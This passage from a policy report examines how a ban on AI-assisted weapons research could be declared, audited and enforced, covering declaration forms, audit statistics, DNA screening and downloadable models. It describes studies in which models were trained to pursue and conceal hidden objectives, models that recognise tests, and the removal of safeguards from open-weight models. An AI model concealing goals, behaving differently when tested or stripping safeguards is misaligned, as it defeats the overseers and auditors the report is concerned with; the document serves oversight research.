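| 25% | Half | 12.5% | 49% |
| 25% | One in five | 5% | 23% |
| 10% | All | 10% | 41% |

Even in the best case, the review body would expect to find only one or two of the five false statements, and it might miss the most dangerous one. But the chance of finding at least one matters to institutions, because the policy lets agencies treat a scientist's violation as a violation by the employer. If five scientists at one university each made a false statement, each would face a 25% chance of being caught, while the university would face a 76% chance that at least one of them was. The university therefore has more reason than any one scientist to worry about an audit, and so to check the statements itself.

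Targeted audits would find more false statements than random ones if the regulator knew where to look. Suppose scientists file 1,000 negative statements, of which five are false, and all five are about projects in a group of 100 on pathogens that spread between people. Suppose also that auditing a false statement always exposes it. A random audit of 250 statements would find 1.25 of the five on average. A regulator that audited the group of 100 first would find all five and have 150 audits left. The forms would need enough detail for the regulator to identify that group.

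Honest scientists also have a reason to avoid answering yes, because it leads to a risk assessment, a possible three-month review and perhaps a refusal, while answering no carries at most a one-in-four chance of an audit. Scientists faced a harsher version of this in 2025. NIH's *NOT-OD-25-127*, which announced that year's suspensions, required all grant holders to identify any of their own projects that met the definition of dangerous research, and allowed no exceptions. An AI regulator would get more candid answers if most declarations led to a few questions at most.

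### A possible declaration for AI searches

A legislature could require a declaration for any search whose scoring rewards or penalises a listed dangerous property, or whose model was trained on controlled data. It could not rely on computing power alone, because the revoked US reporting threshold of 10²³ operations would miss most small specialised models. The table uses invented details to show how the drug company might complete a six-field form.

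| Field | The drug company's entry | What an inspector could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Find a cancer medicine; the score is predicted benefit minus predicted hazard | The scoring code and any instructions to a research agent |
| Scoring model | Toxicity model, version 3, built by the company; digital fingerprint attached | The model file on the company's computers |
| Data class | Toxicity measurements from two suppliers; no controlled pathogen data | Purchase records and the suppliers' records |
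| Tools and laboratory links | One molecule generator and one contract laboratory; the software cannot place orders | Account permissions and the contractor's records |
| Changes of goal | On 3 March, staff cut the weight on hazard from 1 to 0.1, because many cancer drugs harm healthy cells | The dated history of the code |
| Responsible person | The head of computational chemistry, who has authority to stop the search | Employment records and an interview |

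The declaration needs to give the objective in the form the system uses. The description "find a cancer medicine" would be equally true before and after the change in March, but the formula shows that the program now accepts poisons much more readily. The developer of a research agent would have to copy out its instruction word for word, because a summary could omit the important part. The vaccine group would declare that its program rewards immune escape, and this should not count against the group.

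A digital fingerprint is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. Anyone who runs the program on the same file gets the same string, but even a small change to the file produces a different one. The company could keep its model private and submit only the fingerprint. An inspector visiting later could check that the company still had the same file, but not that the company had used it. A scoring formula may be short enough for a competitor to guess and test against the fingerprint, so the company should add random characters to the file before computing the fingerprint and keep a copy of them.

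The data field could use the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels for pathogens, though someone would have to write equivalent levels for toxicity data. A regulator can use the field on tools and laboratories to compare reports from different organisations, much as the OPCW compares imports with exports. If a contract laboratory reported twenty test orders from a developer that had declared no laboratory, the regulator could ask the developer to explain. The developer should also state whether an agent can order materials by itself, because automatic ordering removes a point at which a person might object.

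The field for changes of goal is the hardest to define. When GPT-5 searched for cheaper ingredients in the protein project, it added a sub-goal but did not change what counted as success. Requiring a report for every such step would overwhelm the regulator with reports. Developers could instead report a new or reweighted property in the score, a new target organism, a more restricted class of data or a new link to a laboratory.

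A search whose formula stays the same can drift toward poisons without any of these changes. The form would therefore also need to state a limit on results, which the company would choose and the regulator would accept before the search begins. For example, the company might promise to report if more than ten of its hundred best candidates exceeded a stated level of predicted toxicity. If the results passed the limit and the company reported nothing, a prosecutor could prove the offence from the stored results and the missing notice.

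Last, the form names a responsible person who can understand the search and has the power to stop it. If that person could not stop the search, their signature would give the company someone to blame but do little for safety. The company should also remain liable, so that it could not avoid responsibility by appointing a junior chemist. The publisher of the molecule generator runs no search, so it would leave several of these fields blank. It would need a shorter form about the model's training data and test results before release.

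### Trade secrets and dangerous information

A company's objective can be its most valuable secret, because it may tell a competitor which disease the company is working on and how. The US policy treats reports on privately funded research as proprietary business information "as appropriate", but companies may doubt how long that protection will last. In October 2026 the Association of American Universities sued the government for publishing the names of foreign donors after assuring universities it would not, according to Hunton's *Section 117 Enforcement for Colleges and Universities*. A court temporarily blocked further publication for the association's members, but its order did not cover 92 donors and other entities whose names were already public. A drug company would face the same problem if its objective were published, because an injunction cannot make published information secret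 again.

Developers could keep the detailed records on their own premises and file a short description with the regulator, along with fingerprints of the records. This resembles the "general description" of research that states give the IAEA. It would make theft from the regulator less damaging, but the regulator would find it harder to choose which projects to audit. A reasonable compromise would be filing the general aim, the listed properties in the score and whether each one raises or lowers it. The company could keep the disease target to itself unless an inspector needed it.

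The declarations could also endanger the public. A thief could use a central archive of the most hazardous searches to choose which laboratories to rob, even if it contained no molecules or sequences. An unusual entry might also reveal that a certain approach works. The form should therefore never include the candidate molecules or sequences, and the regulator should keep the names of laboratories separate from the descriptions of their work. Under the US policy, institutions must avoid publicly releasing information that would compromise national security or the safety of research, and the review body must omit such information from its annual public report. An AI regulator could likewise publish the number of declarations, late reports and audits, so that outsiders could judge whether the system was working.

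### Small laboratories

A large drug company already has lawyers, security staff and version-control software, but a university group of four may have only a shared folder and a doctoral student who knows how the code works. The US policy requires institutions with potentially dangerous projects to have a review committee of at least five experts with no conflict of interest. A start-up with six scientists would have trouble finding five who did not work on the project.

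A short form, with much of it filled in automatically, would be better than exempting small organisations. The software that runs a search can record its own version, data files and changes of scoring. An exemption would solve the paperwork problem, but it would leave out the kind of group that a weapons designer could set up. Several small laboratories could share a committee.

Regulators could also avoid asking for the same information with every project. In a separate draft policy on biological hazards, NIH (2026) proposes that an institution describe its procedures and give a written assurance that it will comply. The assurance would be valid for four years once NIH approved it. An AI regulator could accept a similar assurance for a laboratory's security, training and record-keeping, and then require only the six project fields for each search. The assurance couldn't replace those fields,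 because even a well-run laboratory can start a dangerous search.

### Projects that change course

Annual reports suit a chemical plant, which may make the same product for twenty years, but an AI system can finish a search before the next report is due. The US policy deals with changes by requiring continuous evaluation, updates when the aims change and the 24-hour notice, but it does not make clear when the 24 hours begin. If a program starts producing dangerous results at midnight on Friday and a chemist opens the file on Monday, the company would say that the period began on Monday. A regulator might argue that it began on Friday, because someone should have been monitoring the program.

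An agreed limit on results would largely settle this, because the software could record when the search passed the limit and stop automatically. The 24 hours would run from that record, whether or not anyone had read it. A company would therefore no longer benefit from not looking, as it does under a rule that depends on knowledge. If the limit were too strict, false alarms would be common, and each one could delay a vaccine group by a weekend during an epidemic. The regulator could let the group continue while it waited for an answer, provided it sent nothing to a laboratory.

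The developer would still choose which software kept the record, and a dishonest developer could switch it off or run a second, undeclared search elsewhere. Either act would at least be deliberate and would make the declaration false.

### Using AI to process declarations

A regulator that received thousands of declarations would have to analyse them. Reports filed under the Biological Weapons Convention achieve little because nobody has that job. In March 2026 the OPCW's scientific advisers proposed using AI to process chemical declarations. The system would digitise old and new declarations, extract the relevant data and store them securely in a searchable form that lets staff trace each item to its source. AI could also look for patterns, inconsistencies and anomalies in large datasets. The advisers propose these tools as a supplement to existing verification methods, with people making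 the final judgements.

This remains a proposal, and the advisers say that the organisation would first need secure computers, rules for handling data and access to specialists who can evaluate such systems. It would suit AI declarations fairly well, because much of the work would be comparing entries. Software could flag a laboratory's report of a customer who filed nothing, or a company that had lowered the weight on hazard three times in a year. It would be less reliable on free text, especially if developers used language models to write plausible explanations. A searchable archive would also be more useful to a thief than paper files. If a developer and its contractor agreed on a false account, their forms would match and the software would find no inconsistency.

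## What could an auditor find out?

When a developer and its contractor agree on a false declaration, the only evidence of the lie will be in the underlying files. An auditor from outside the project examines those files and judges whether the declarations and the conduct comply with the rule. To enforce a ban on optimising research toward weapons, an auditor could examine a model, a project or a whole organisation.

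Testing a model shows what the software can do. The publisher of the molecule generator could fail such a test even if nobody had ever used the generator to look for a poison. In a project audit, the auditor reconstructs one search, from its objective to its results and what people did with them. An audit of an organisation covers its routine practices, such as who may change a scoring formula, whether the records are complete, and what happens when a chemist raises a concern. Prosecutors would mostly need project audits, but the best-documented AI audits of 2026 examined models or companies' own risk assessments.

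### The records of one search

Suppose an auditor visits the drug company whose search for a cancer medicine keeps returning toxic compounds. The scoring code shows whether predicted hazard raises or lowers a candidate's score, and its dated history shows who cut the weight on hazard from 1 to 0.1. The company may not have run the stored code, so the auditor can rerun it with the same model, starting molecules and random seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices. If the result matches the stored ranking, that ranking very probably came from the declared code. A large mismatch suggests that the company used another formula. Small differences mean little, because new hardware or a software update can cause them.

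A research agent's objective is written as text, so the auditor needs everything the model received, including the developer's standing instructions and any documents loaded with the request. Those instructions can change the meaning of a request that looks harmless on its own.

Records of training data show what a model could have learned. If the law controlled the most hazardous pathogen data, an auditor who found some of it held without a permit would have evidence of an offence and would not need to interpret the search. Finding none proves less, since somebody may have trained the model further on another computer. To check for this, the auditor can compare the model's digital fingerprint with the declared one and test whether the model does suspiciously well on a subject that its declared data barely covers.

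An agent's logs are the best evidence of a research trajectory because they record its plans, the tools it used and the order of events. They would show whether the vaccine agent in the earlier example started designing a virus on its own, and whether anybody opened the file. An agent's written explanation of a step may not give the real reason for it, so the auditor should rely more on the commands the agent ran and the files it produced.

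Logs can also be missing for mundane reasons. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on its contractor platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. The raw transcripts survived, so the company could search them later. But an auditor who had asked for the safety log in March 2026 would have found no record of this traffic, and might have taken that as a sign that nothing was wrong.

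Orders placed with laboratories are harder to falsify because a separate company holds a copy. They also show which candidates the customer cared about. If the drug company ordered tests only on its safest candidates, the toxic ones look like a by-product, but if it ordered tests on the most toxic, it has to explain why. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because that is where a digital sequence becomes a physical molecule. But a project done entirely on a computer involves no orders, and a laboratory with its own synthesis machine may not need to place any.

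### What the records leave open

Even with good records, an auditor can seldom tell what a user intended. The users in the five cases of suspected biological misuse that Anthropic published in September 2026 were working scientists. Anthropic had their requests and knew that some had hidden where they were or what the research was for, but CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company said it could not "assert that they intended harm". Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* adds that a review of 30 days of activity found about 35 distinct research efforts with potentially concerning features, and that Anthropic was equally unsure of their purpose.

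Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the findings before publication, was more certain than Anthropic. He called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. He may be right, and he may know things about the institutions involved that the chats didn't show. But the records as Anthropic described them support its cautious reading better than his. They would have been enough to apply a rule based on conduct, such as failing to declare a search or hiding its purpose from a supplier.

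Anthropic also saw only what these scientists did with Claude. It closed their accounts, which a company may do on suspicion, but it could not visit their laboratories to see what they did next.

### Looking for a hidden objective

Auditors can read the drug company's scoring formula, but a general-purpose model has no such formula, and its training might have given it aims that appear in no document. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers ran an experiment to test whether outsiders can find such an aim.

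In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) first trained a language model to have a hidden objective. Developers often train language models with the help of a reward model, a second program that scores the first one's answers. The researchers wrote documents describing 52 supposed errors in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained their model on these documents, then trained it to exploit some of the errors. The model also exploited others that it had only encountered in the documents, which is good evidence that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, whatever the user wanted. The researchers also trained it not to admit to this aim.

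Four teams who knew none of this then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three could examine its internal workings and training data, and all three uncovered the aim. They questioned the model, searched the data and used a technique that breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. The fourth team could only question the model, as an ordinary customer can, and did not find the aim.

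Auditors should ask for full access, but one failed team is weak evidence that they need it, and we can't tell from the exercise whether access to the internal workings or to the training data made the difference. The training data was unusually helpful because it contained documents describing the behaviour the teams were looking for. A developer hiding a weapons objective would be unlikely to leave such documents in the training set. The teams also knew there was something to find, which an auditor on an ordinary visit would not know.

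AuditBench, a larger follow-up from 2026 by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, dealt with some of these weaknesses. It contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour among them, and none of the models discloses its behaviour when asked directly. An AI agent did the auditing with a different set of tools each time, so that the researchers could compare the tools. Hidden behaviour was easier to detect in models that had learned it from documents than in models that had learned it from examples, which suggests that the 2025 teams had a fairly easy case. The agent did best with tools that had another model write many varied questions. Tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped, but several that worked well in isolation gave the agent little help.

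This partly contradicts the lesson of the first exercise. The agent may have been bad at using what the internal tools revealed, in which case human experts would gain more from those tools. In both studies, though, the researchers knew the right answer because they had planted it. An auditor of a real model has no known answer to check against, so one who finds nothing cannot tell whether they missed something.

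### Why design tools need a different audit

Little of this carries over to a biological design tool. A protein model takes a sequence or a structure and returns another one, so an auditor can't question it in English or have another program write it a thousand varied questions. Chan and colleagues find that alignment techniques, which developers use to make general models behave as intended, transfer poorly to biological ones. They see more promise in studying the internal workings of biological models, mainly to check whether a developer has removed a hazardous ability or only hidden it.

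With a design tool, the hidden objective is more likely to be outside the model, in the few lines of code that select candidates. Code this short is easier to audit, but its labels may be false. In the toy search from earlier, a dishonest company could train a second toxicity model, name it "benefit" and declare a formula that looked like ordinary medicine. The auditor can catch this by running a few hundred familiar substances through the scoring model, including common medicines and well-known industrial hazards. If the hazards score high for benefit, the label is false. The check needs no new or dangerous candidates, and a competent chemist could prepare the set in advance.

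An honest model can also become part of a dangerous system. Chan and colleagues cite work in which adding software that lets a model plan and use tools led it to give help it would not have given alone. An auditor who tested the general model and the design tool separately might therefore pass both and miss what the two can do together. Testing them together, as the laboratory uses them, would cost more, and the auditor would have to repeat the test whenever the setup changed.

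### Testing what a model can do

Capability tests are the most common evidence about models because they are easy to repeat. In June 2025, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* counted the biological tests that companies reported. Automatically marked question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Scores on these sets are easy to compare between models and over time, but they measure knowledge, and an attacker needs much more than knowledge.

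SecureBio, which helped to analyse the novices' laboratory trial, also tests unreleased models for their developers. Its work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows what a capable outsider can learn in a week. From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. The model outscored the human experts on all four of SecureBio's question sets. It scored 52% on a set about practical virology, the highest score SecureBio had recorded.

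The practical tasks were less conclusive. GPT-5.5 refused so many of the protein-design tasks that too few runs remained for a firm judgement. Some responses began with a refusal but still included part of the answer. On several tasks its accuracy was therefore higher than the share of runs it had not refused, so counting refusals alone would understate the help it gave. Three scientists who spent about 22 hours in open conversation with the model judged that its caution probably limits the help it gives beginners, but that its high-level reasoning could still be useful to experts.

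SecureBio did not systematically test how well the model's safeguards would withstand a determined user, so it drew no conclusion on that. It also could not judge how reliably the released product would refuse, because the filter customers would have was off during the tests. These are reasonable limits for a week's work. A court would also have to remember that none of the results concerns anything a customer had done.

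### Checking a company's own risk report

Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports that assess how much danger its models pose, and has let outsiders check parts of those assessments. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that outside reviews of chemical and biological weapons risk should at least match SecureBio's review of a recent risk report. In that arrangement, the assessor receives all the non-public data behind the company's judgement, asks follow-up questions and publishes its own conclusions.

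METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers a different section, on the danger that models could automate research and development. It examines Anthropic's claim, made in February 2026, that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low. The reviewers saw unpublished material and redacted passages, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions. They did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion, although METR (2026) accepted the conclusion because of other evidence. This kind of finding is useful to a regulator because a law could penalise a company for failing to support its claim about a risk, without waiting for a disaster to show whether the claim was true.

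Both reviews began from a case that the company had written. An assessor given all the data behind a judgement still lacks any data that the company never thought to collect. In its August report, quoted by The Next Web, Anthropic admitted that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The filters had been off on those platforms. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from very low to low, and wrote that the discovery made other, similar problems more likely. An auditor could have found the gap by asking for a list of every way anyone could reach a model and then testing some of them. That would mean auditing the organisation, which takes longer than checking an argument.

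Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 for chemical and biological weapons risks, though it gave outside reviewers a near-final version to assess other dangers, such as the model acting on its own. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* therefore relies on public evidence. It agrees that the model probably falls short of Anthropic's upper threshold, CB-2, but finds little evidence behind that judgement. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the tests that mattered most, and only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. Using token prices and salaries, the review roughly estimates that human participants in one design task had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate its ability. An auditor with access could have measured the effect by rerunning the task with a larger budget for the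 model.

Anthropic had also changed its CB-2 threshold, which used to cover models that could "significantly help" expert groups to make new weapons. According to The Next Web, it now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic concedes that its models may provide significant help, but finds that they do not meet the new threshold. An auditor who checks a company against its own rule can only report whether the company followed the latest version. Under a legal ban, the company could not change the wording itself.

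### Ten projects among a million

An auditor who visits one laboratory can spend a week on it, but a regulator watching a whole country's research would need software to choose which projects to examine. Even if that software were very accurate, most of the projects it picked would be innocent, because so few projects are weapons work.

Suppose that scientists run a million AI-assisted projects in a year and ten of them break the ban. A detector reads the declarations and logs. It catches 99% of prohibited projects and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 9.9 of the ten on average, but 1% of the other 999,990 comes to about 10,000. In general, if p is the share of projects that are prohibited, s the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of harmless projects that it flags, then the chance that a flagged project is prohibited is

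ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Here that is about 0.1%. A regulator that opened a criminal investigation for every flag would ruin many careers for each weapons project it stopped.

A second stage of review changes the figures if it uses different evidence. Reviewers might ask each flagged laboratory for its scoring history and its orders, then visit those whose answers are inconsistent. The table assumes that the questions keep 90% of the prohibited projects and 5% of the harmless ones under review, and that the visits keep 90% and 2%.

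| Stage | Prohibited projects still under suspicion | Harmless projects still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 10 | 999,990 |
| After the detector | 9.9 | About 10,000 |
| After written questions | 8.9 | About 500 |
| After visits | 8.0 | About 10 |

At the end, nearly half the remaining suspect projects are prohibited, enough to justify a serious investigation. The detector misses very little, but about one prohibited project is wrongly cleared at each of the next two stages, the written questions and the visits. At two hours a file, the written questions would take about 20,000 hours, or a year's work for twelve people. A national agency could afford that, and this workload is why the first response to a flag should be small. If the second stage only reread the same logs, it would tend to repeat the detector's mistakes and clear far fewer harmless projects.

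Anthropic searched its contractor transcripts in a similar way. According to The Next Web, a Claude model read every message people sent in the eleven months and marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing, which left 62. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 testing transcripts. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations had possible dual uses. Staff cleared far more transcripts by identifying who wrote them than by reading them. They would need to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts to estimate what the model missed.

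The 99% detection rate is the least reliable number in the invented example, because ten real cases a year are too few to measure it. A regulator would have to plant imitation projects and count how many the detector found, much as the auditing researchers planted objectives in their models. Real offenders would also study the detector. If it caught only two in ten carefully disguised projects, it would still produce the same 10,000 false alarms.

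Better warning signs would help at every stage, and the indicators of AI misuse proposed by the OPCW's scientific advisers could supply some. An inspector looking for a team of specialist chemists might now find only a subscription to a cloud laboratory. The advisers also warn that people can misuse these tools without malice, through ignorance, lack of expertise or too much trust in the software's output. An indicator is therefore a reason to ask questions, and several indicators would be a stronger reason if they did not all come from the same source.

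### Models that change after the audit

An audit covers only the versions of a model that the auditor tested, and a developer may adjust the model many times before and after its release. SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5.5 during one week in April. It asks for versions as close as possible to the one customers will use, with the same tools and safeguards, and also for versions without safeguards, in case somebody gets around them. It reports which versions it received. *SecureBio's GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, for example, includes results from a likely launch version and from a variant with the safeguards removed.

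A certificate could identify the exact files by their fingerprints, list the tools and settings, and lapse when any of them changed. Applied strictly, this rule would require developers to seek a new certificate every week for trivial repairs. A regulator could let them rerun a short set of tests after small changes and require a full audit only for new training data, new tools or a new link to a laboratory. For a model that anyone can download, the certificate would cover only the published file, not changes users made later.

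Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, and a developer can help them do so. In 2015, American regulators exposed software in Volkswagen's diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions while they ran. Investigators discovered the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. An AI auditor can likewise compare test results with logs of real use, or place test tasks inside an ordinary-looking project. SecureBio keeps some questions private and checks whether a model does worse on them than on questions others have seen, which would suggest that the model had learned the test. A protein model is very unlikely to recognise an audit, since it receives only sequences and structures. Its owner could still prepare a clean copy for the visit, so the auditor should choose which past results to reproduce without announcing the choice in advance.

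### Who pays, and who sees the results

Companies currently choose most of their own auditors, and can stop inviting one that embarrasses them. SecureBio accepts money from some developers to cover its costs and discloses which ones. It refuses any payment that depends on the result, and publishes its own report so that a company cannot quote it out of context. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable findings. These are good rules, but SecureBio has to enforce them on itself. A regulator could further reduce the pressure on auditors to please companies by assigning auditors and paying them from a levy on the industry.

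By contrast, Anthropic had a Claude model review its August risk report with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review took 24 minutes and opened with a disclosure that a Claude model was assessing an assessment of Claude models. The Next Web lists its criticisms, which Anthropic published and called fair. One was that the company had removed an incident from the report entirely when it could have described it in general terms. A review like this is cheap and can cover more documents than a person would read in a month. It might be a sensible first pass, but it should not count as an outside check. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to oversee the company, can demand an external audit of these reports but had not done so by mid-August.

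Some audit findings are dangerous to disclose. An auditor who asks a model for dangerous output will have a record of the answer, and one who examines the drug company's search will see its most poisonous candidates. SecureBio withholds material that could help an attacker, and says whether the omissions affect its conclusions. In a project audit, the auditor could work on the company's own computers, leave the molecules there and report only how many exceeded the agreed limit. Findings are harder to keep secret in a trial, because the defence is entitled to challenge the evidence. Courts already hear classified evidence behind closed doors in espionage cases, and would need a similar procedure for these findings. Auditors who elicit dangerous output would need the same legal protection as other safety testers.

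### Who can demand an audit?

Almost everything described so far happened because a company agreed to it, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including the source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

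These powers would cover GPT-5.5 but not the drug company's toxicity model, which is far too small and narrow. Whether they cover a large protein model depends on what counts as general-purpose, which is still disputed. Because the powers concern the model and its developer, a Commission expert could establish that a model was able to design toxins, but could not use these provisions to inspect a customer's laboratory notebook to see whether the model had designed any.

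American state laws have so far concentrated on the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors, but does not require them to hire any. That threshold is a thousand times the computing power at which the revoked federal rule began to cover biological models. Whether Illinois's SB 315 applies to specialised scientific software also depends on how it defines the developers it covers. An audit duty tied to the size of the training run or the company's revenue would leave out a start-up with a small toxicity model.

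California's Assembly Bill 1405, proposed in 2025, would create a register of AI auditors. Auditors would enrol with a state agency, and people could report their misconduct. A register of this kind could help a regulator find a competent chemist and avoid a dishonest one. It would not give the chemist a right to enter a laboratory, so the drug company could decline the visit.

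## How could the ban be enforced against those who do not cooperate?

A regulator can fine a drug company that refuses an audit, or take it to court, because the company has a known address, money and a business to lose. Other offenders are harder to reach because they may be anonymous, work in a laboratory that no agency knows about, live in another country or belong to a government weapons programme.

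### Anonymous users of downloadable models

The developer of a hosted model receives every request its users make. According to War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, the users in the five cases Anthropic disclosed had hidden their countries, but the company could still read what they asked. A downloaded model runs on the user's own computer, even offline, so its publisher sees no requests, has no account to close and can't recall the copies.

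Suppose the weapons designer downloads the molecule generator and changes its scoring at home. He has broken almost any version of the ban, but the police have no reason to suspect him. They catch many collectors of illegal images by looking for known images on the networks where collectors exchange files. The designer doesn't need to exchange anything, and a new molecule wouldn't match any known file. The police would probably learn of his search only if somebody reported him, they seized his computer for another reason, or he tried to buy materials.

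Publishers could make AI tools harder to misuse by building in safeguards, but few do. A survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Many of the others may be too harmless to need them, so the figure is a poor guide to how many dangerous tools lack protection. The number of tools is growing quickly. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. A newer database, described in Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, contains 1,196.

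Users can also remove safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Steph Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models and found that they were comparable in ability to the leading models and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". Guerra would like developers to build tamper-resistant safeguards but doubts that they will ever manage it.

A regulator therefore has to act mainly before a model's release or after somebody has used it. Before release, the law could require publishers to test their models and bar them from releasing the few most dangerous ones. After release, it could order websites to remove a model, which would slow its spread without affecting existing copies. Companies that rent out computing power could check their customers, though a small molecule generator may run on an office computer. A ban on use would still help once the police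 had a lead, because the designer's computer might contain the altered scoring code and the ranked results.

### Transfers that customs officers cannot see

Customs officers can inspect physical goods, but a model may leave the country as a download, an attachment or a password to a shared server. SIPRI's Kolja Brockmann explains that these "intangible transfers", as export officials call them, are much less visible to the authorities, who have to rely on investigations such as specialised audits using digital forensics. Some researchers don't realise that they are exporters, so a missing licence application may be an honest mistake.

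Digital forensics means recovering and analysing computer data for use as evidence. An investigator with access to the publisher's server can check which accounts downloaded a model and when, recover some deleted messages, and compare the file's fingerprint with that of a copy found elsewhere. If the copy has been trained further, its fingerprint will differ, and the investigator will have to compare the two models' internal values or behaviour instead. Old logs may no longer exist, and a user may have disguised their computer's location. Forensics is therefore much more useful for proving a suspected transfer than for discovering one.

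The investigator also needs the right to examine the computer. If the recipient is abroad, that country's government has to help, and most countries won't extradite people for something that is legal under their own law. Several countries therefore have a practical reason to adopt the same offence, even if they can't agree on a treaty.

A country with a large market can also influence companies outside its borders. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that US conditions for selling synthetic DNA may lead foreign suppliers to screen their orders without a multilateral agreement. The same pressure would work on a foreign company that sells access to an AI model. It would have little effect on a university group that gives its software away, because the group has no sales to lose.

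### Laboratories that no agency knows about

In December 2022, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a building that was supposed to be empty. Inside was an unlicensed laboratory with about a thousand mice and many vials, some labelled with the names of dangerous pathogens. The company behind it sold medical test kits. Prosecutors charged its operator with distributing misbranded kits and making false statements to the Food and Drug Administration, not with making a weapon. The laboratory did not depend on federal research grants, so nobody had a reason to inspect it under the rules attached to those grants.

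An AI project of the same size would be even less conspicuous, since it could consist of two people and a computer. A legislature could require such groups to register, but a group with something to hide would not register. It would still need outside suppliers to make what it had designed, and they are easier to find and regulate than the group itself.

### Screening DNA orders

Synthetic DNA is the best-developed example of control through suppliers. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces screening to the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, which showed how the technology could be misused. Private organisations then developed screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily.

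The supplier's software compares each order with databases of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. If the customer cannot explain the order, the supplier can refuse it without proving that the customer wants a weapon, whereas a prosecutor would need much stronger evidence.

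Voluntary screening puts careful DNA suppliers at a disadvantage. Gammack, who works in the industry, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that checks cost money and delay orders, so a supplier that skips them may win the business. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also asked Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory, in an open letter reported in The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The request is convenient for AI companies because DNA suppliers would bear most of the cost, but the suppliers' support makes it more persuasive.

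US rules changed twice in the autumn of 2026. Ram (2026) explained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that, from 13 October, the existing standard would require suppliers to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, not only those that resemble sequences on a government list. The government had promised guidance on applying this requirement but had not issued it by 2 October. On 5 November, the White House replaced the whole framework with a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6.

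NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the new rules:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. A benchtop synthesiser is a machine that makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
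- Suppliers also have to confirm who their customers are, tell the authorities about suspicious orders and store their records for eight years or more.
- A new synthesiser must refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked.

NIST will maintain the list of concerning sequences and test suppliers' checks by trying to defeat them. Earlier rules largely relied on suppliers' own statements that they complied. The penalties, which include up to five years without federal funding, are much the same as those in the July policy on gain-of-function research. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

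Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but warned that NIST has a lot of work to do in a short time without assured funding (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of *Science*'s reporting). If NIST falls behind, suppliers could wait months for certification, or the agency could certify them after only a superficial test.

### The bill to cover everyone else

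NSTM-6 doesn't cover privately funded companies and individuals, so the weapons designer could lawfully buy from a supplier that had never applied for certification. Suppliers that serve both covered and private customers may decide to screen every order, but those that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

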